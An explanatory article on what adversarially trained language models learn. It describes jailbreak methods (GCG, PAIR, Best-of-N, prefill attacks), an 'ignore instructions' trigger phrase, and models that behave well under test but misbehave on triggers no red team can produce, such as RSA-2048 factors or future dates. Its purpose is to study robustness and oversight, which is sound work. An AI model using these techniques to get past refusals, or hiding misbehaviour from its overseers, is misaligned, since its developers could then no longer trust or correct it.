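# What adversarially trained language models were observed to learn

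## Adversarial training and three accounts of what it teaches

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable. People or programs, together called the red team, search for inputs on which the model fails, developers train the model to behave correctly on those inputs, and the search starts again. The method developed in image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. Developers of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, use it mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

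After a few rounds of adversarial training, a model is usually much harder to break with the attacks it was trained on, but this doesn't show what it learned. It may have learned what its overseers (the people whose wishes the training is supposed to convey) object to in general. It may have learned only what attacks look like. Or it may have learned a rule that matches the overseers' wishes everywhere the red team could check but fails somewhere else.

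### The loop and its objective

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to refuse to help with burglary. A red team writes or generates prompts that ask for such help in disguise. A person or a grading program labels each of the model's answers as harmful or harmless. The developer then trains the model on the prompts that drew harmful answers, paired with the right response, usually a refusal. Those prompts mostly stop working, so the red team has to find new ones that work on the retrained model.

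Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, ran a loop of this kind. In each round they built a new pool of attacks against the latest version of the model and kept only the prompts that led to a harmful answer. For one of their two models, a small Llama, a round took about 228,000 attack attempts.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what such a loop is trying to achieve, for image classifiers, as a single optimisation problem:

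$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change the attacker makes to the picture, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network is. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change that does the most damage. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ so that even this worst change does little damage, on average over pictures from $\mathcal{D}$. If the whole expression is near zero, almost no allowed change fools the network, but changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might.

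Akhondzadeh and colleagues give a version for language models, which amounts to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} H_\theta(x, x')\Big]$$

Now $x$ is a harmful request and $A(x)$ is the set of prompts that the adversary can construct from it. $H_\theta(x, x')$ is the probability that the model, given the disguised prompt $x'$, writes an answer that helps with the original request. Training should keep this probability low even for the prompt in $A(x)$ that makes it highest. The probability would be zero for a model that refused every message, so developers also include harmless prompts paired with ordinary answers in the training data.

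In practice, adversarial training falls short of the formula in several ways that affect what a model can learn. One is that the search for the worst input is incomplete. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust their search, because they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers. Searching over text takes much more computation and is much less thorough. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn that even when an attack never succeeds in their tests, more searching might find a successful prompt.

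The training set of harmful requests is also finite. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish the empirical robust risk, which is the worst-case loss averaged over the training set, from the population robust risk, which is the same loss averaged over everything people might write. Training directly lowers the empirical risk. They argue that the gap between the two is why models that withstand elaborate optimised attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense.

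Adversarial training also needs a correct label for each altered input. Mądry and colleagues keep $\mathcal{S}$ small enough that an altered image of a cat still shows a cat, so the original label still applies. Rewriting a prompt can turn it into a different question, and someone has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. A red-team prompt is therefore useful for training only if someone can grade the response.

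### The attacks

The experiments on language models draw on a fairly small stock of attack methods:

- GCG appends a string, often gibberish to a human reader, that a program has optimised using the model's own gradients.
- PAIR has a second language model write prompts and revise them according to how the target responds; *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that it finds jailbreaks within about twenty queries.
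- TAP works like PAIR but follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones.
- Best-of-N tries random variations of one request, for instance in spelling or capitalisation, until one gets through.
- Persuasion prompts surround the request with the kinds of argument that people use to win each other over.
- Translation moves the request into a language that safety training covered thinly.

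A held-out attack is one that experimenters use to test a model but not to train it. *MixAT* (2025), for example, trained models on persuasion prompts combined with small numerical perturbations of the input, then tested them on attacks including TAP, PAIR and GCG. The usefulness of such a test depends on how much the held-out attack differs from the training attacks. Hu and colleagues call GCG and Best-of-N prompts model-specific because they exploit quirks of one model and mostly fail on others. A model that resists gibberish suffixes may not resist a translated or reworded request, which is ordinary language that happened to be outside the training set.

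### Three accounts

The hopeful account, general intent, is that the model learned to recognise and avoid what its overseers object to, whatever the input looks like. *some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the reasoning. A model may do well on its training data by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. A comment under the post gives the example of dog pictures that all carry a faint artefact from the researchers' image processing, so the rules "contains a dog" and "contains the artefact" fit the data equally well. An adversary who can remove the artefact but leave the dog produces pictures on which the two rules disagree, and training on those pictures removes the wrong rule. On this view, training against enough varied attacks might stop the model from relying on any feature except the one its overseers care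 about.

The patchwork-heuristics account holds that training removes some shortcuts and installs others. The model ends up with many local rules, each covering attacks it was trained on or features that they share. One important kind of local rule is attack recognition, which means refusing an input because it has features of a known attack method, regardless of what it asks for. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains how attack recognition arises in defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model processes. Phrases such as "ignore instructions" are frequent in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones. If $w$ is such a phrase and $P(\text{attack}\mid w\in x)$ is high in the training data, then detecting $w$ reduces the loss about as much as judging the request would, and is much easier.

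Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such shortcuts using only harmless inputs. They put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. An undefended Llama 3 model refused the first question in 0.5% of prompts and the second in 4%. After training with a prompt-injection defence called StruQ, it refused the first in 6% and the second in 90%. Injected instructions tend to come late in a prompt, and the defended model apparently treated a late position as a sign of an attack.

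Li and colleagues' summary overstates their evidence on trigger words. They put the effect at 40 to 50 percentage points for both fine-tuned models and stand-alone filters, but their figures show a jump of that size in only two of the filters. The fine-tuned models refused between 0% and 16% of harmless prompts containing trigger words, compared with 7% and 3% for the same models without a defence. Even for the two filters, trigger words explain only part of the jump. When they deleted the words, one filter's refusal rate fell from 54% to 24%, but the other's fell only from 58% to 48%. The fine-tuned defences also learned from prepared collections of attacks, without repeated rounds against the latest model. The position result therefore shows that attack-heavy data can teach a model to recognise attacks, but not whether the full loop does so.

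The remaining account is the reachable-distribution proxy. Here the model learned one coherent rule that agrees with the overseers' wishes on every input the red team can produce and label, but not beyond. One such rule is "avoid whatever a grader would mark as harmful". It gives the right result wherever graders judge correctly, and therefore throughout a well-run training process, but the wrong result for kinds of harm that graders can't see. The glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* has older terms for a related contrast in models that themselves pursue objectives. A robustly aligned model pursues the intended objective across distributions, while a pseudo-aligned model merely appears to on the training data.

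Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes inputs that a red team can't test. Nobody can show a model the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that no one has managed to factor, or convincing proof that someone has cured cancer. Other inputs could be built but would be reckless to try, such as a real opportunity for a capable system to escape human control. Carlsmith calls the behaviour that developers can safely observe the "accessible behavioral profile". A reachable-distribution proxy is a rule that produces good behaviour throughout this profile but bad behaviour outside it. A model that behaved well only because it expected a chance to misbehave later would be an extreme instance.

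There is a decent argument that such proxies are unlikely, because a language model learns concepts like harm and theft from ordinary text before adversarial training begins, and a substitute that matched them across thousands of varied attacks would have to be rather contrived. But the grader rule above isn't contrived, and fitting the training data doesn't determine which rule a model learns. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a network that learns to sort objects that differ in both colour and shape, so either feature would work. When the experimenters swap the colours, they find that the network always learned colour, because that rule was easier for training to find. Which rule is easier for a language model to learn during adversarial training is an empirical question.

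The accounts make different predictions about four kinds of evidence.

| | General intent | Patchwork heuristics | Reachable-distribution proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks | Refuses, about as reliably as for trained attacks | Fails on attacks that share no features with the trained ones | Refuses, if a red team could have produced them |
| Harmless lookalikes | Answers | Refuses those that carry the marks of an attack | Answers, if a red team could have produced them |
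| Inputs no red team can produce | Behaves as the overseers wish | Gives no ground to expect good behaviour | Fails wherever the rule and the wishes part |
| Internals | One feature for "objectionable" drives refusal | Separate features for separate attacks, wordings or formats | One feature drives refusal, and may look like the feature for "objectionable" |

Harmless lookalikes are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones on the surface. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) builds them systematically by picking out the words that most influence a model's refusal of a harmful request, then writing a new request that keeps those words but has a harmless purpose, such as defending a computer system. If the model refuses the new request, that suggests the words caused the refusal. It isn't proof, because a model that understood the overseers' intent but was very cautious would also refuse some borderline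 requests. The evidence for the patchwork account is stronger when refusals closely follow one feature, as they followed position in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

*Deceptive Alignment* distinguishes a model that has adopted the training objective as its own from one that only represents the objective as part of its knowledge about the world. Finding a feature for "my overseers would object" inside a model is consistent with either case. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes too, and even this tests only the inputs the experimenter can supply.

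### A filter with three possible rules

The predictions differ in the following invented example. A bank wants a filter that blocks every message to its help desk asking for access to an account without the owner's consent. The red team writes some of these messages with scrambled spelling, some with a tearful story, and some in Welsh. The bank trains the filter to block them and to pass a large sample of harmless mail, all in correct, matter-of-fact English. Some of the harmless mail comes from head office and carries a digital signature that the red team can't forge.

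Three rules get every training message right:

- Intent rule: block a message if it asks for entry without the owner's consent.
- Patchwork rule: block a message if it has scrambled spelling, tells a tearful story or is in Welsh.
- Proxy rule: block a message if it asks for entry without the owner's consent and carries no head-office signature.

No amount of staring at the training results will show which rule the filter follows. New messages can.

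| Test message | Intent rule | Patchwork rule | Proxy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neat English verse asking for entry to a neighbour's account | Block | Pass (wrong) | Block |
| A customer asking in Welsh to reset her own password | Pass | Block (wrong) | Pass |
| A signed note in plain English from a dishonest manager at head office, asking for entry to a customer's account without consent | Block | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |

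The verse and the Welsh customer each separate the patchwork rule from the other two. Only the signed note separates the intent rule from the proxy rule, and the red team could not have written it without head office's key. If head office lent the red team its key, the next round of training could include such notes and remove the proxy rule. A better-equipped red team therefore makes a proxy less likely to survive training, but it can't rule one out. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that the space of possible prompts is far too large to enumerate, so a gap always remains between the failures that developers identify and those that nobody foresaw. In some of Carlsmith's cases, developers have nothing equivalent to the key that they could give a red team.

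### What a held-out test can settle

If a model fails on a held-out attack that a red team could have produced, as the patchwork rule fails on the verse, the failure is evidence for patchwork heuristics, because both of the other accounts predicted a refusal. It isn't proof, because the model may instead lack some relevant knowledge, a possibility the LessWrong post brings out. Suppose a classifier that should flag injuries in stories passes a scene in which someone is shot. It may not have learned that bullets injure people, or it may have learned this but flag only wounds from swords and knives, because nearly all the injuries in its training data were of that sort. Only the second is a local rule in the sense meant here. The pattern of failures also helps distinguish a patchwork from a general rule learned a little badly. The general rule should fail at similar rates across attack styles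 of similar difficulty, whereas the patchwork's failures should be concentrated in particular styles.

Success on the same attack is weaker evidence than it seems. If the attack closely resembles one used in training, a local rule may cover it too, so the test barely counts against the patchwork account. If the attack is very different, success makes the patchwork account less likely, but general intent and the proxy predicted that success equally well, so both become more likely in the same proportion. Someone who thought general intent twice as likely as a proxy before the test has no reason to change that ratio afterwards, even after a hundred more tests of the same kind. Changing it requires evidence on which the two accounts make different predictions, and their predictions about behaviour differ only in cases the red team can't reach.

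Confidence in untested behaviour is still possible. Carlsmith remarks that he can be quite sure a close friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. He also notes that an AI system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, and a bank whose head office employs no dishonest managers can accept the proxy rule. But his confidence in the friend rests on a great deal of other knowledge about people, and we have little comparable knowledge about language models. Experimenters can partly make up for this by planting a misbehaviour in a model, hiding its trigger from the red team, and supplying the trigger themselves after adversarial training.

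## What the training objective leaves undetermined

The worry about inputs that no red team can produce predates today's chat assistants. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), building on proposals by Paul Christiano, who mentored the work at OpenAI. They ask for a model that always behaves "acceptably", which allows for honest mistakes and for failing to do anything interesting. Christiano wanted "acceptable" defined so that developers would be happy with a model that was always acceptable and did well on average, and so that requiring acceptable behaviour wouldn't make a hard training problem much harder.

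### Inputs that are easier to recognise than to write

Testing gives surprisingly weak support even for this. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on $n$ training inputs and then meets $m$ inputs in use, all drawn from the same source. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in use is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

If a model handles a million training inputs without failing, the odds that it will fail at least once on a million inputs in use are still roughly even. Reducing that probability to 1% takes about 99 training inputs for every input in use, a ratio Hubinger considers hard to achieve. Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate would start from a more favorable assumption and calculate a lower probability.

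The formula also holds only if the inputs in use resemble those in training, and a model could behave differently on the two. Christiano's example is the number RSA-2048, mentioned above, whose factors nobody has found. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains the factors can check for them with a single multiplication, but the red team would have to factor the number to write such a prompt. Hubinger generalises this to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A model trained on web text could also look for signs that the present is later than anything in its training data. A red team can put a future date in a prompt but can't include real news from that date. For some other conditions, nobody knows whether any input satisfies them.

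None of this is a reason to think that training tends to produce such models. In Hubinger's post, the reason comes from a separate hypothesis that the model has aims of its own and is waiting for a chance to pursue them. Such a model might not need a signal, because it could misbehave at random, rarely enough that training would probably miss it.

Christiano's proposed remedy was to let the adversary describe an input instead of writing it. Nobody can write a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, but anyone can write the description "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Christiano wanted the adversary to be able to easily find a description on which the model misbehaves, if one exists. He also wanted it to be feasible for a model to behave acceptably on every description the adversary is allowed to use. This second requirement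 excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the failure is part of the description.

Hubinger replaces that exclusion with a weighting. For a description $\alpha$, the model's penalty is

$$P(\alpha \text{ holds in use}) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid \alpha \text{ holds in use}),$$

and the adversary looks for the $\alpha$ that makes it largest. A bizarre description now does little harm, because it will almost never hold. The product is the probability that the described situation arises and the model misbehaves in it, so it can't exceed the total probability of misbehaviour, but it can fall far short. If a model has a thousand unrelated triggers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, the worst single trigger accounts for a thousandth of the danger. The adversary would need one description that covers them all.

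Someone also has to estimate the second factor without running the model on the input, since nobody has the input. Hubinger proposes using an "amplified" version of the model, a stronger overseer built from the model itself, with people involved at least at the beginning. He hopes the overseer will have all the model's knowledge and can therefore identify every condition the model might be checking. He concedes that the model must be unable to deceive the overseer, and that this depends heavily on tools for reading the inside of a network. The proposal therefore replaces the hard problem of producing the inputs with the hard problem of building such an overseer.

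Later work has also tried to avoid the need to find specific inputs. The post *Latent Adversarial Training* starts from the same contrast between searching for inputs and searching for whole distributions of them. Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations, in the hope of producing the state that an unavailable input would have caused. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. It aims to calculate such quantities from a network's structure at least as accurately as sampling would. ARC says the plan depends on components that may not work as hoped.

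### From a training set to everything people write

Most prompts that break chat models are nothing like the factors of RSA-2048. A person can write them easily, and the developers simply didn't include them. Hu and colleagues try to put a number on how much this can matter. Write $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ for the robust loss, meaning the worst loss an attacker can cause by slightly perturbing prompt $x$, where $y$ is a harmful answer that the model should not give. The two risks described earlier are then

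$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta), \qquad R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\,[\ell(x,y;\theta)].$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\tilde q$ is the distribution of prompts and harmful answers in natural language as a whole.

Nobody can sample from $\tilde q$ directly, so Hu and colleagues use a substitute. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, where an ordinary language model only continues from left to right. Given a harmful answer, it can propose prompts that might have led to it. Write $R_{\text{diff}}$ for the risk when the harmful answers still come from natural language but the diffusion model supplies the prompts. Their Theorem 3.1 makes two assumptions:

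- The robust loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value.
- The total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts and natural prompts for the same harmful answer, averaged over harmful answers, is at most $\varepsilon$.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The conclusion is

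$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The bound holds because, for any fixed harmful answer, both risks average the same loss and differ only in the weight they give each prompt. Shifting a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight from some prompts to others changes the average by at most $2M\varepsilon$, and it changes by that much if the loss is $-M$ on every prompt that loses weight and $M$ on every prompt that gains it. Averaging over harmful answers preserves the bound.

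Let the loss be 1 when the language model fails and 0 otherwise, so that $M=1$. If the language model fails on 2% of the diffusion model's prompts and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the theorem implies that it fails on at most 12% of natural prompts. But if 30% of natural prompts are in languages the diffusion model never uses, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to at least 62%.

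Nearly everything therefore depends on $\varepsilon$, and Hu and colleagues assume a value for it but do not measure it. Measuring it would be hard, because that requires knowing the natural distribution that the diffusion model is meant to replace. As evidence for their assumption, they report that one attack succeeded less often as they trained on more prompts generated by a diffusion model. That attack also takes its prompts from a diffusion model, so the result is weak evidence that such prompts resemble what people write. $M$ is less of a problem, because a developer can cap the loss by clipping it.

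The theorem also doesn't cover the step from the training prompts to $R_{\text{diff}}$. It compares the population with everything the diffusion model might write, but Hu and colleagues trained on 1,600 prompts, the 16 most effective out of a thousand for each of 100 harmful behaviours. The population risk is an average, so it can be close to zero even for a model that fails on every prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, since such prompts have practically no weight in what people write today.

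### After a complying opening

The gap discussed so far is between prompts, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues point to another that can arise on a single prompt the model has trained on. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the prompt and everything it has written so far, so every partial answer is in effect a new situation. Training on a fixed refusal makes each token of that refusal more likely, given the tokens before it, but doesn't directly train the model on what to write after "Sure, here is how".

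They define the recovery probability to express this. Let $x$ be the harmful request, $x'$ the disguised prompt and $w$ the part of the answer already on the page. Then

$$r_\theta(x',w)=\Pr\big[\text{the finished answer explicitly refuses } x \,\big|\, x',\, w\big],$$

where the model with parameters $\theta$ writes the rest of the answer. With nothing on the page, this is the ordinary refusal rate. With a complying opening on the page, it is the chance that the model turns back. A low value doesn't have to mean harmful help, since the model might also produce gibberish. Writing $\pi_\theta(v\mid x',w)$ for the probability that the next token is $v$, the recovery probability satisfies

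$$r_\theta(x',w)=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x',w)\; r_\theta(x',wv).$$

So recovery from $w$ depends only on what the model does at $w$ and at longer openings that begin with $w$.

Proposition 1 follows from this. If the training loss never evaluates a particular complying opening or anything that could come after it, and the model's behaviour in each situation can vary independently, then two models exist with exactly the same training loss, one that always recovers from that opening and one that never does. Their ordinary refusal rates differ by no more than the probability of reaching the opening.

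In an invented example, the prompt is a disguised request for help with a burglary, and the training target is "Sorry, I can't help with that."

```
(nothing written yet)
├── "Sorry,"  0.99 ── "I can't help with that."      refuses
└── "Sure,"   0.01 ─┬─ "but I won't do that."        refuses
                    └─ "try the back window."        complies
```

Two models share the probabilities shown, and both finish the refusal with certainty after "Sorry,". They differ only after "Sure,".

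| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of turning back after "Sure," | 1 | 0 |
| Training loss, $-\ln 0.99$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Refusal rate from the start | 100% | 99% |
| Refusal rate when someone forces "Sure," | 100% | 0% |

About ten of a thousand answers sampled from model B would comply, which would be enough to identify it. If "Sure," had a probability of one in 100,000, a thousand samples would have only about a 1% chance of including an answer that complies. An attacker has better options than repeated sampling. Some systems let the user start the model's answer with a compliant prefill, the opening words of a complying answer. A new way of disguising the request may also make the model likely to produce "Sure," on its own.

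Proposition 2 shows that training against harmful answers as well can still leave the recovery probability undetermined. Hu and colleagues train this way, with a loss that makes a refusal more likely and one particular harmful answer less likely. Suppose that harmful answer is "Sure, try the back window." After "Sure," the loss penalises only the next word, "try". A model can satisfy it completely by moving all the probability to "but", which starts a refusal, or to "use", which starts different advice about burglary. Under the same independence assumption, recovery probabilities of 1 and 0 again give equal loss.

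Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method trains the model on whatever openings it produces. They give a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, the undisguised request, sometimes with an instruction saying the request is harmful. The model in training, the student, receives only the disguised prompt and writes an answer. At each token of a harmful answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at the same point. For example, if the student has written "Sure," and the teacher would refuse from there, the student learns to refuse from there too.

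Proposition 3 says how much this can achieve. Let $K(w)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the student's and the teacher's ways of continuing from $w$. It equals the sum of the divergences at each later token, averaged over answers the student might write. Then

$$\big|r_{\text{student}}(x',w)-r_{\text{teacher}}(x,w)\big|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}.$$

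If $K(w)$ is 0.02, the bound implies that the student recovers at least 80% of the time when the teacher recovers 90% of the time, and at most 20% of the time when the teacher recovers 10% of the time. Once $K(w)$ reaches 2, the bound allows any recovery probability. Answers in the experiments could be up to 256 tokens long, and at that length an average divergence of 0.008 per token would be enough to reach this point.

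Training doesn't directly minimise $K(w)$ either. Akhondzadeh and colleagues train only on answers that a grading program marks as harmful, average over tokens rather than summing as the theorem does, and group together all tokens outside the teacher's 100 most likely. They acknowledge that, as a result, a small training loss doesn't guarantee a small $K(w)$. Training also doesn't correct an opening that the student never writes during training, so this method could also miss a "Sure," with a one-in-100,000 chance of appearing.

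### What shared parameters change

Propositions 1 and 2 assume that a model's behaviour after "Sure," can vary freely while its behaviour everywhere else stays fixed. Real networks don't work like that, since the same parameters produce the next token in every situation. If the assumption were used to predict what networks learn, it would imply that training on a million pictures of cats leaves a network's label for the next cat undetermined, yet trained networks mostly get the next cat right. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say that the propositions describe what the objective determines, not how a network with shared parameters generalises.

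A toy calculation shows how a term shared across situations can determine behavior that the training objective doesn't. Let a model's log-odds of refusing be the sum of a shared term and a term specific to the situation. Before training, the model refuses 50% of the time at the start of its response (log-odds 0) and 1% of the time after "Sure," (log-odds −4.6). Training then raises the refusal rate at the start to 99% (log-odds 4.6). Gradient descent pushes equally on the shared and specific terms, so each rises by 2.3. Only the shared increase applies after "Sure," where the refusal rate rises from 1% to 9%. If the shared term counts three times as heavily in both situations, that rate reaches 39%. With no shared term, it stays at 1%. All three models refuse 99% of the time at the start and have the same training loss.

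The loss doesn't determine which of these a real model resembles. That depends on how the network was wired before adversarial training began. If the network already had one judgement of harm that influenced refusal in every situation, it would behave like the model with the heavy shared term, and general intent would be a fair description of what it learned. If it had a patchwork of separate rules, it would share little between situations. A reachable-distribution proxy could share a great deal between situations and still fail when shown the factors of RSA-2048, because the rule it applies everywhere could include that exception.

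Akhondzadeh and colleagues have some evidence that sharing matters. Over repeated rounds, their models also became safer on plain harmful requests, which the theory doesn't directly predict, and the student eventually recovered more often than its first teacher. But they found that models trained by Hu and colleagues' method mostly stop refusing after being forced to begin with a few words of compliance. This is consistent with the propositions, though Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't consider it a direct test of the theory.

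## The injury classifier: training against human attackers

Christiano also proposed a more practical experiment that uses only inputs people can write. Redwood Research, an AI alignment nonprofit, carried it out with paid contractors as the red team. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting filter, which was meant to keep a story-writing language model from ever writing that a character gets injured. Injury was an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophe. The researchers wanted a failure that ordinary people could recognise but no program could check for.

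The team hoped to build a filter in which nobody could find a failure, but fell well short. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing". Redwood Research later added a notice to its original announcement, conceding that the tone had been too positive. The team's reassessment of its classifier is as informative as the published results about what the classifier learned from adversarial training.

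### The story task and its filter

The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth that did not introduce or worsen a physical injury to a person or animal, even by implication. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model proposed sentences, and a separate 304-million-parameter classifier estimated the probability that each one broke this rule. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times. The team trained only the classifier against attacks.

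Much of the generator's training data was fiction about the teenage spy Alex Rider, because the team had accidentally sorted its archive of stories alphabetically before taking the first part. Ziegler agreed with Filan that this could make the test of ordinary reliability narrower than it looks, since spy stories contain particular kinds of injury.

Contractors labelled each snippet (a prompt and its completion) as injurious, not injurious or unsure, and the team counted "unsure" as injurious for training. The first training set had 166,210 snippets, of which 10% were injurious. The team had raised that share by picking prompts that were likely to lead to violence. The team also repeated injurious snippets up to five times during training to bring the two classes closer to balance.

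### Three attacks

In the first attack, contractors wrote prompts and completions from scratch on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 snippets. Partway through, the team replaced the target with a classifier trained on the first batch, so contractors would have to find new weaknesses.

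The second attack used GPT-3 to reword the contractors' snippets from the first, and the team kept 12,514 rewordings that the classifier accepted. People then relabelled these, since rewording a snippet can remove the injury. Checking a snippet takes a person much less time than writing a new one.

For the third attack, contractors started from an existing injurious snippet and edited it until the classifier accepted it. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The page also used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words the score was most sensitive to. Contractors produced 4,904 of these tool-assisted rewrites for training, and the team again updated the target classifier once during collection.

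The team had also tried to automate the attack, with little success. A program can alter a snippet until the classifier accepts it, but it can't determine whether the altered snippet still contains an injury. Ziegler pointed out that if a program could do that, the team should have used it as the classifier.

To measure what each kind of attack contributed, Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers, starting with a baseline that saw no attacks and adding one kind of attack at a time. For every attack snippet they added, they removed a random snippet from the original set, so each classifier trained on 166,210 snippets and none could do better merely because it had seen more text. But attack snippets were injurious more often than ordinary ones, so the last classifier trained on roughly 21,000 distinct injurious snippets and the baseline on about 16,600. This could account for some of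 the difference between them.

| Classifier | Attack snippets in training | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 2 | 25.5% |
| With manual attacks | 1,492 | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 14,006 | 2 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 18,910 | 2 | 24.5% |

### Reliability on ordinary stories

A filter could avoid every injury by rejecting everything, so the team needed to limit how cautious the filter was. They asked people to compare filtered completions with unfiltered ones and chose the lowest threshold at which people still preferred the filtered ones about half the time, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 48%. These thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter accepted a completion only if the classifier put the chance of injury below about one in 500.

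The team then collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for violence. People marked 2,447 of them as injurious, or 2.4%. The final classifier let through 2 of these and rejected 24.5% of the 97,586 harmless snippets. The share of injuries among accepted completions is therefore

$$\frac{2}{97{,}586\times(1-0.245)+2}\approx 0.0027\%.$$

Before filtering, one completion in 41 was injurious. After filtering, it was about one in 37,000.

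Adversarial training did not measurably contribute to this improvement. The baseline classifier, trained without any attack examples, also missed two injuries, and the same calculation gives it practically the same rate. The reliability came from ordinary training data and a very low threshold. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the task may also have helped, because a story can continue in many equally good ways and a filter can discard half of them without much loss. Writing a correct proof would leave less room for this kind of filtering.

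However, two misses are too few to show that adversarial training had no effect. By the usual 95% interval for rare events, two observed misses are compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, so the final classifier could be three times as reliable as the baseline without the difference showing up in this test. Higher thresholds allow a better comparison because every classifier misses more injuries there, and Ziegler and colleagues still saw no meaningful difference on ordinary stories. If training on the attacks had given the classifier a much better general idea of injury, it should have done somewhat better on these stories, even with 11% less ordinary training data.

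The calculation above also assumes that the system draws one completion per prompt. In use, it keeps drawing until the classifier accepts something, which gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake in violent scenes. Suppose that a classifier misses one injury in a thousand and accepts three quarters of harmless completions. For a quiet scene in which 2% of completions are injurious, about 0.003% of the accepted ones will be. In the middle of a sword fight, where 90% are injurious, the share is

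$$\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.75}\approx 1.2\%.$$

Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each prompt according to how many attempts it would probably need. They estimated 0.003% for the baseline and 0.002% for the final classifier, but the error bars were too wide to separate the two. They suspect even those error bars are too narrow, since the sample could easily have missed a few failures on heavily weighted prompts.

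The missed snippets also vary in how clearly they involve injury. The baseline and the final classifier both missed a line about remembering one's "past life", which implies that somebody once died. The final classifier caught the baseline's other miss, in which a speaker hopes not to die forgotten and then adds "Not like Alex". But it missed a remark the baseline had caught, that a character hadn't looked so good the last time someone saw him, which might describe an injury or a hangover. The researchers judged only the line about Alex to be clearly injurious.

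### How much harder the classifier was to break

In the final test, contractors attacked the classifiers without knowing which one they faced. The table gives the average time they took to find a snippet that contained an injury but that the classifier accepted, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
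| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training doubled the attackers' work for both kinds of attack measured. The increase is much larger than chance would explain, but the classifier had trained on both kinds.

The gain was also small for a project that aimed to make failures practically impossible to find. A commenter under Redwood's announcement had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Ziegler answered that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that 4,900 rewrites weren't much for a network of this size to learn from.

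The tool helped less than Redwood first thought. An informal trial had suggested that it made contractors ten times as productive, but in the controlled comparison it made them about 1.5 times as productive against the baseline classifier and 1.7 times against the final one. The announcement had also compared the $8 cost of finding a failure with the tool to the $10,000 it would cost to find one by labelling random snippets. As another commenter noted, the comparison is unfair because people who search deliberately without the tool also do far better than random labelling.

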